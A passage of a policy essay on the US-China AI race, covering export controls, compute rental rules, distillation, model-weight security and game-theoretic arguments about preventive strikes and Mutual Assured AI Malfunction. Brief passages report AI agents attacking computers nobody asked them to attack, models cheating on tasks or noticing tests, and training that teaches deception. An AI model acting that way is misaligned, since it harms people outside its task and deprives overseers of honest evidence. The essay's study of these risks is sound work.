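Amodei and Anthropic avoid the problem by making a weaker claim, that a lead would strengthen the democracies' bargaining position. It would attract allies, help the democracies set technical and legal norms, and give Beijing a reason to negotiate. A lead of 12 to 24 months could well achieve some of that, even if knowledge leaks and China keeps its nuclear weapons. But a country that might accept serious risks to avoid permanent subjugation would be foolish to accept the same risks for a better position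 in negotiations. Politicians who call AI a race for survival are relying on the stronger claim that a lead would be decisive, but the evidence mostly supports the weaker one.

### Whether a democracy would hold the power safely

The case for the fifth premise starts from the fact that dictatorships have always needed soldiers, police officers and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Aschenbrenner fears that robotic forces and AI surveillance would remove this weakness and make a dictatorship permanent. He says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and so wants institutions that can correct their mistakes. Anthropic adds that the Chinese government already uses facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications on a vast scale in Xinjiang. Someone can doubt much of the rest of the argument and still think a Chinese lead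 would be worse than an American one.

But the same technology would remove the same protection in the United States. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also worries that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with such AI on their own. He wants a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the country, among other safeguards. The fifth premise therefore depends on laws that the United States had not passed when he proposed them, and that a government with overwhelming power might ignore.

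The other danger is that nobody would hold the power. Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, which warns that AI could escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when it discusses China. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei answers that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The essay gives reason to doubt this. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and he acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

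The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that Amodei's strategy is against American security interests whatever one thinks of China. In a passage Mateusz quotes, Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. This conclusion assumes that the winner would fail to control what it had built, which is uncertain. But the premises that make a small lead valuable also make that failure more likely. In the growth example above, the leader's first doubling of ability takes six months, while the doubling from 4 to 8 takes six and a half weeks. Its developers would have only those six and a half weeks to find a fault in one system before they were dealing with another twice as capable.

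## How the United States tries to keep its advantage

The American government has tried since 2022 to protect the country's lead in AI. The United States can lose that lead through chips that leave the country, computing time rented to foreign companies, the answers models give their users, or stolen files. The government polices chips and rented computing time, while companies are mostly responsible for protecting their models' answers and their files.

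### Chips and the machines that make them

The export controls of October 2022 required a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send China any chip that exceeded two limits, one on how fast it calculated and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip, the H100, but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s.

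In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and began to rate chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of calculations per second × number of bits in each value

An H100 does about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400 but more memory than the H100. Memory matters more for running a model than for training one, so the H20 was good for serving customers but poor for training a frontier model.

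The controls on chipmaking equipment depend on allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer of a chip several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. In December 2024 the United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Anthropic says China still cannot make this memory at scale. It wants the US government to further restrict deep ultraviolet machines and the servicing of those already in China.

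Some chips reach China despite US export controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Huawei obtained processors through an intermediary from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Since January 2025, BIS has told chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is for a data center unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, it narrowed the ways they can do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

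### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. In April 2025 it required a license for the H20, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion in unsold stock and broken commitments. That summer it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

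BIS began reviewing H200 applications individually in January 2026. Washington approved ten Chinese customers and routed the chips through the United States, where it collected a 25 percent tariff. But in July the BIS official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August Beijing had let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s. Each American license covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

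Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Revenue of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price, so either Nvidia sold many of them in other quarters or the count is too high.

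In early December 2026, Nvidia could legally sell the H200 to China with a license but was not doing so, and the newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. Congress was close to writing the Blackwell ban into law. On December 3, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would forbid Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. Beijing had denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

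Export controls have probably widened the gap in compute more than the gap in model performance. The United States has roughly nine times China's compute, yet the best Chinese open models were closer to the frontier at launch in 2026 than DeepSeek-R1 was in January 2025. Chinese companies kept up partly by using chips they did not own.

### Rented compute

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were barred from buying. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers equipped with restricted American chips.

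The new rule took effect on November 19. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, including at linked data centers that work as one. That is about 760 H200s, or about 200 of Nvidia's much more powerful B300s. Training the 100-billion-parameter model from the example in the first section would take about seven and a half months on 760 H200s.

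Morrison Foerster says the rule also covers chips that a data center bought for other customers and later assigned to Chinese ones. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat should worry any operator that wants Nvidia's next chips. To prevent diversion, the rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

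BIS depends on chip sellers and data centers to identify their customers, and shell companies can make this difficult. A Chinese developer could also stay under the threshold by renting small batches of chips from unconnected providers. These batches would be enough to answer users' queries but not to train a very large model, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data.

The clearest evidence of the rule's likely effect comes from unnamed people familiar with the companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute entirely. What this would do to China's lag is easy to estimate. A developer's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, so

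average lag = lag at launch + (time between releases ÷ 2)

If Moonshot's models are two months behind at launch, their average lag is five months when the company releases one every six months and eight months when it releases one every 12. A slowdown at Moonshot alone would add three months to the lag, unless another Chinese company released a comparable model in the meantime or Moonshot published smaller updates, as it did in 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro followed K3 by about four months.

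No comparable control covers raising money. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot was considering a $5 billion share offering in Hong Kong with Western banks. At the late November price of $7.19 an hour for a B300, $5 billion would rent about 79,000 B300s for a year, almost 400 times the new threshold. If the rule works, Moonshot could not spend the money that way.

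### Distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to copy its models' answers. By its count, MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and information from partners. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, because the American companies hold the records.

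If an exchange averages 2,000 fragments of text, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contain 26 billion, far too few to replace the trillions a model learns from in the first stage of training. Later stages need much less. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that 800,000 examples written with R1's help could teach smaller models to reason much better. MiniMax's collection was therefore large enough to matter a great deal, while DeepSeek's was at most a supplement.

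To keep others from copying their models, companies look for groups of accounts that behave alike, check customers' identities, and show users a summary of a model's reasoning rather than the full text. Detection is difficult because someone collecting training data can look much like an ordinary heavy user and can buy access through a reseller. The government has mostly offered support. The White House science office published a memo on the problem, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that such copying is illegal, which suggests that current law is unclear.

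These defenses seem to work at least some of the time. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for the delay, and that new limits on rented compute could push the release to 2027. If so, Zhipu had been relying on American models' answers. But Zhipu still made progress. In November 2026, it released GLM-5.4, which combines an existing 750-billion-parameter model with a new design. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times its size.

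### Theft of models and research secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once. In 2024 RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
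| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or a dishonest employee | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

If Chinese leaders came to believe that one model would decide the contest between the two countries, its developer would need SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, to protect it. RAND judged that companies could not reach SL5 soon and would need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said the security measures it added in May 2025 were not designed to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as the best-resourced states. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended roughly SL4 for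 a model able to automate AI research. Both standards fell short of SL5, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued that a lead in AI could bring military superiority.

One way Anthropic makes its model weights harder to steal is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in under two minutes at ten gigabytes a second, but would need more than eleven days at one megabyte a second, which would give the company time to notice.

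Research secrets are hard to protect because they may fit on a page or in someone's memory. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for copying confidential files about the company's AI hardware while secretly working with Chinese companies. Researchers can also leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce most agreements that forbid it.

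Federal rules on exporting models have loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration never enforced them, and the November 2026 rule removed them. Stealing a model is still a crime, but companies now decide for themselves how well to guard their models.

### Customers and restricted releases

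American AI companies also restrict Chinese access to their services. OpenAI blocked access to its developer service from China in 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and refused customers more than half owned by Chinese companies, even if they operated elsewhere. Without such a rule, a Chinese company could have used a subsidiary in Singapore to collect training data. The ban works only if Anthropic knows who owns its customers, and the fraudulent accounts it reported five months later show that buyers can easily misstate who they are.

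A restricted release limits access further because the company picks each customer. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, it greatly reduced opportunities for distillation and misuse, but it also gave up most of the revenue the model could have earned. A developer that needs to pay for its data centers cannot do this with every model, so restricted releases mostly delay copying.

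### Selling chips or withholding them

Anthropic and many members of Congress want to deny China advanced chips. Nvidia and David Sacks have argued for selling it at least some, so that Chinese companies build on American technology. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports.

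The argument for selling Nvidia's chips to China is that it discourages Chinese developers from switching to Huawei's. Programmers write software for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's tools, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes time and causes errors. As long as Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers to pay for its next chip and find the faults in its software, while Nvidia earns money for research. The United States also keeps the power to cut China off later, although this gives the Chinese government good reason not to become dependent.

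The case for denying American chips to China is that Chinese companies can use them to train AI models right away. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". The same executive dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

Much of this dispute is about time. Suppose China makes one unit of compute in the first year. Suppose also that its production doubles every year if the United States denies it chips, but grows by only 60 percent a year if the United States sells it three units a year.

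| End of year | China's total compute if denied chips | China's total compute if sold chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 15 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 31 | 30.8 |
| 6 | 63 | 44.3 |

Under these invented growth rates, denying China chips leaves it with less compute for four years and more from the fifth. Someone who expects AI to be able to do its own research within three years should therefore prefer denial, even if Nvidia is right about its effect on Chinese industry. The case for selling is stronger if the contest is expected to last decades. Sacks' position fits his view that winning means a world that uses American technology, and Anthropic's fits its expectation of transformative AI by 2028. The calculation also assumes that denial speeds up Chinese production, which is doubtful.

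### Chinese chip production

Chinese chipmakers are taking over their home market, but market share is a poor measure of how much they produce. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a similar forecast by analysts. If China makes 30 units of compute and imports 70, its own chips have 30 percent of the market. If imports then fall to three, the Chinese share rises to 91 percent, even though Chinese factories make no more than before.

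Total output is a more informative measure, and by that measure China is far behind, with Huawei making at most about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would equal about 158,000 B300s, close to the top of the Institute for Progress's range for Huawei's 2026 output. If the Hong Kong count is right, Beijing was holding back about as much computing power as Huawei could make at best in 2026.

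In September 2026, Huawei moved up the release of the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). This is a problem for the theory that denying China American chips speeds up Chinese production. Denial gives Huawei more customers, but Huawei already sells everything it makes. To make more, it needs better equipment and more memory, and US export controls restrict both. For the same reason, selling H200s to China would take few sales from Huawei in the near term.

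The theory also fits the dates poorly. China began its Made in China 2025 program and its main chip investment fund years before October 2022. When the United States offered H200s in 2026, Beijing restricted them, so relaxing the American controls did not end the drive for self-reliance. Still, the controls probably strengthened that drive, since they showed Chinese companies that Washington could cut off their supplies without warning. The effect could become important in the 2030s if Chinese firms learn to make the equipment they now lack. Through at least 2027, the production figures support the case for withholding chips.

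### What protection costs, and gains, for safety

Protecting models from theft helps safety no matter who the thief is. A developer can monitor how people use a model that runs on its own computers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If someone steals the weights, the developer can do neither for that copy, and the thief can train the safeguards away.

Distillation carries a similar risk, because it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards against misuse. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. A model can therefore be nearly as capable as American ones and much easier to misuse. Distillation may not have caused the difference, since DeepSeek may have put less work into safeguards.

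The same measures also make it harder for outsiders to find problems. A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that the model is cheating on a task or has noticed that it is being tested. When a company shows only a summary of the reasoning to stop competitors from copying it, independent researchers lose this evidence. A restricted release leaves out most academics, and strict secrecy inside a company leaves fewer employees who know enough to object.

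Secrecy also keeps safety findings from the Chinese developers who may need them. If an American company discovers that a common training method teaches models to deceive their testers, everyone is safer if Moonshot's engineers find out as well, since a Chinese system that escaped control would also affect other countries. But some safety research, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, makes models more useful, so sharing it can also help a competitor.

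Companies could reduce this conflict by treating weights and findings differently. Weights need the strongest protection available, and publishing them adds little to what a trusted outside tester can learn by questioning the model. Test results, descriptions of failures and methods for detecting deception are much safer to share, and a company can usually remove the details that would help someone build a better model. But a company in a close race has a commercial reason to call all of it secret, and outsiders could not easily tell which secrets were necessary.

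## How a growing lead can provoke the country behind

Americans who support chip controls, secrecy and faster construction mostly see them as ways to stay safe. The Chinese government can see the same measures as preparation for domination and may decide to act before the American lead grows further.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem, known as the security dilemma, in 1978. Steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so both arm. Both can end up less secure, even if neither wanted to attack. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

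With AI, the two kinds of preparation look much the same. A model that finds software flaws is useful for both, and a data center can switch from serving office workers to planning drone strikes within a day. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes. Rendall and colleagues worry that two governments could therefore enter a confrontation each expecting to win, perhaps because one doesn't know that hackers have already compromised its systems.

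A country may provoke its rival even when it means to show restraint. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

### The commitment problem

Uncertainty drives the security dilemma, but the commitment problem can lead to war even between governments that understand each other perfectly. James Fearon set out the commitment problem in 1995, and Robert Powell developed it in 2006.

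Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. If they went to war today, each would have an even chance of winning and would lose 10 by fighting, so war would be worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Both would do better to split the 100 peacefully. But suppose both know that in a year the leader's chance of winning will be 90 percent. War would then be worth 10 − 10 = 0 to the follower, so the leader could demand nearly everything and get it.

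To avoid a war today, the leader would promise to leave the follower 45 for good, since it would keep 55 instead of the 40 it would get from war. But nothing would make the leader keep this promise a year later. The follower must choose between 40 now and roughly nothing later, so it fights.

Powell showed that the danger depends on how far and how fast power shifts compared with what the two sides would lose by fighting. The leading country can compensate the country behind for a small shift, but can hardly do so if the latter's position suddenly collapses. If AI research speeds itself up as some developers expect, power could shift unusually fast. Amodei's plan to share AI's benefits with adversaries who stop competing is the kind of promise Fearon described, and Beijing would have reason to doubt that anyone could enforce it.

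### When acting early pays

A simple inequality captures the weaker country's choice. It takes preventive action if

p × q × L > c

Here q is the chance that the leader reaches dominance if nobody interferes, L is the follower's loss if that happens, p is the chance that acting prevents it, and c is what the follower loses by acting, including from retaliation.

Suppose the follower would lose 100 (L) if the leader reached dominance, and attacking would cost the follower 20 (c). If the follower thinks the leader has a 10 percent chance of reaching dominance (q = 0.1), and that an attack has an even chance of preventing it, the expected benefit of attacking is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. That is less than the cost, so the follower waits. If q rises to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the expected benefit rises to 30, which exceeds the cost, so the follower attacks.

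In practice, p would probably change too. A leader with better AI can find and fix flaws in its own software, spread its work over more data centers and keep more copies of its models. The following table uses invented numbers in which q rises and p falls as the lead grows.

| Lead | q | p | p × q × L | If c is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 | Waits |
| 12 months | 0.4 | 0.55 | 22 | Acts |
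| 18 months | 0.7 | 0.4 | 28 | Acts |
| 24 months | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 | Waits |

On these numbers, the follower is most dangerous when the lead is large enough to frighten it but still small enough to stop. A follower that foresees the situation in the last row has another reason to act in the situation in the second, because it will lose the chance to stop the lead if it waits.

The follower's loss from acting varies even more than the other terms. A covert hack might have only a 30 percent chance of working and carry a loss of 1. With q at 0.1, its expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 3, which makes it worthwhile even at a lead of six months. We should therefore expect spying and quiet sabotage long before missile strikes.

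The country behind has to estimate all these quantities, so its beliefs matter as much as capabilities. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables behind a decision to attack. A RAND study of the same question, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, found that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Import AI infers that explaining to politicians how powerful AI may become could make war more likely.

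Beijing does not seem to hold those beliefs yet. In 2026 it restricted its companies' imports of H200 chips, which it probably would not have done if it thought American dominance was close.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the temptation to act early could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They base this idea on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. They call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

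The argument is that a country racing to superintelligence puts its rival's survival at risk whether it keeps or loses control of its AI. The rival will therefore disable the project whichever outcome it expects. Since countries can foresee this, none of them gains by starting such a project.

The rival could choose from a ladder of measures:

1. Spies learn what the project is doing.
2. Insiders tamper with training data or model weights, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints.
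3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data center's cooling or power.
4. Missiles destroy data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary because training is unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which gives a saboteur good cover. They also doubt that putting a project underground would protect it, because construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. They believe MAIM already describes the situation between the two countries, but would like governments to reinforce it. Hendrycks and colleagues want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centers, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

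There are precedents for such sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear program and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programs. But Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea had few. A closer parallel, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention, is the American debate in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. Although the United States was far stronger and China did not yet have a bomb, the Americans held back, and China tested one in October 1964.

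### Objections to MAIM

Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, raises several of the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The first is that neither government could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues had partly answered this by writing that spying on most AI companies takes only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. The threat of sabotage would also give each side leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules.

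The answer about spying was probably fair for 2025, but it depends on companies remaining badly protected. If American developers reached the security levels that RAND recommends for preventing theft, Beijing would no longer be able to see what they were doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a sabotage regime is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. Better security would reduce both, probably by different amounts in the two countries.

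Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI research becomes automated gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues identify the start of fully autonomous AI research as a danger point, and they want governments to distinguish such projects from ordinary consumer services. They also ask each side to explain its escalation ladder in advance. That would clarify what a government might do, but not when it would act during a gradual change.

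The number of targets also makes sabotage harder. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If the leading country had 20 sites that could each continue the work, and an attack on any one had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the chance of stopping all 20 would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that a saboteur needs to spoil only one training run, and that a single corrupted piece of software might do so at every site. This is a good answer while the model is in training, but not once the model exists and its owner can copy it.

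The leader also has a reason to hurry. Mazarr points out that if it reaches superintelligence before anyone strikes, it may be able to block the attack. The threat of attack could then encourage a faster and more secret project instead of deterring one.

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which would create what he and two RAND colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that if AI projects become resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles is left. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this danger by developing more cyberweapons, so that nobody has to use missiles, and by building data centers far from cities.

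The race could also lead to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn violent. An attack on Taiwan's factories would stop the flow of new chips to American companies, but the chips already in their data centers would keep running. The attack would therefore be a slow and extremely destructive way to stop a project close to completion.

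Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The two governments would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would hide, disperse and defend its own. He argues that peace in the Cold War came from each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also by RAND researchers, favors resilience too.

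Resilience lowers p, so it makes attacks less attractive. But it does not reduce q, and it removes the restraint that MAIM was supposed to place on a country racing for dominance. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no one gains sudden dominance. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion should find his plan much less reassuring. In either case, MAIM looks more like a description of what frightened governments might do than a dependable way to keep the peace.

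### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence to argue against it. Supporters of a race must assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that, if it raced, the United States would face war with its rivals, loss of control, and a threat to its own democracy from whoever controlled the system.

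They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realize what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely given the chips and electricity it would need. Or China might believe it could still win, but only if the race were so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

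Fourth, China might see that it was losing and still decide that an attack would fail or do China more harm than good. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, although they think leaders might take the risk if they could see an intelligence explosion under way. Katzke and Futerman anticipate this objection and argue that a rival might expect a limited strike to stay limited. This possibility shows only that war could happen.

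They also dismiss the first way too quickly. The United States might race now because it expected China to join the race later, or because American companies were competing with one another. The argument also doesn't apply directly to someone who wants a lead only to bargain from a stronger position, because that person doesn't accept the assumption of decisive advantage. It may still apply indirectly, since whether war breaks out depends on what Beijing believes the Americans want.

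The second half of *The Manhattan Trap* is about whether the two countries could both hold back. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. Their payoff table seems to contain a slip, because the printed numbers make restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. Swapping the payoffs for the cases where only one side races gives the game they describe, with the American payoff first:

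| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let t be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Restraint is then worth 10t to the United States, and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Restraint is better whenever t is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. If these payoffs are right, even weak evidence that China will hold back would be enough to make restraint the better choice for the United States.

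The conclusion depends almost entirely on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2. If it were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50 percent confident that China would not race. If it were 12, racing would be better whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that both dislike.

Other writers disagree about the game because they disagree about this number. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude, like Katzke and Futerman, that mutual restraint is rational for both countries. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues instead that both will race even if they know the technology is unsafe, because they share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies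 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring more growth. Adding "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes Root's model less stable, but adding shared catastrophic risks can make cooperation possible.

A government's decision to build therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks its own AI would be. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered the US estimate of the chance that China would build superintelligence to below 10 percent.

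### What people do in simulations

Simulations offer some evidence about how people might behave, though participants don't face the real consequences of their choices. RAND has run a series of exercises in which participants discuss a national security crisis during the development of advanced AI with a simulated national security advisor. In the scenario described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who expected a large advantage for the first country to develop AGI wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the inequality, since a larger expected advantage raises both q and L. But the exercise was about how the United States should respond, so it provides little evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if they were behind.

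In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which teams play governments and AI companies, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes resort to military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Katzke and Futerman report that this happens "regularly". The difference in frequency matters because military action in half of the games would be a much stronger warning than military action in one out of ten.

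By contrast, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 in which changing the players' level of AI capability made no observable difference to their strategies. This suggests that an ordinary lead in military AI is not especially provocative. But the games treated AI as an aid to existing forces, so they don't show how players would react to a rival about to achieve superintelligence.

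### Whether parity is more dangerous

Some theories of war imply that a clear American lead would be safer than a narrow one. A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that war is most likely when a rising challenger catches up with the dominant power, because both can then expect to win. A country that is far behind knows it would lose. In the inequality, its p is low and its c is high.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 partly supports this. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to end the monopoly, and had little means of doing so. The American lead discouraged a direct attack, but the Soviets still blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and built their own bomb as fast as they could.

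In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the rivalry more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite Kreps among writers who think AI could reduce the misperceptions that cause wars. Fearon argues that countermeasures can protect nuclear deterrents from AI. If so, the follower's L is much smaller than the race's advocates suppose, and China could fall well behind without fearing for its survival. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, which implies a low q.

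Parity also gives the United States a reason to act. If Chinese models were catching up, the American position would be the one declining, and the same inequality would apply with the roles reversed. CNAS, a Washington think tank, wants American policymakers to rehearse the decision to block a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it. That may be prudent planning, but the recommendation is public and could alarm Chinese officials.

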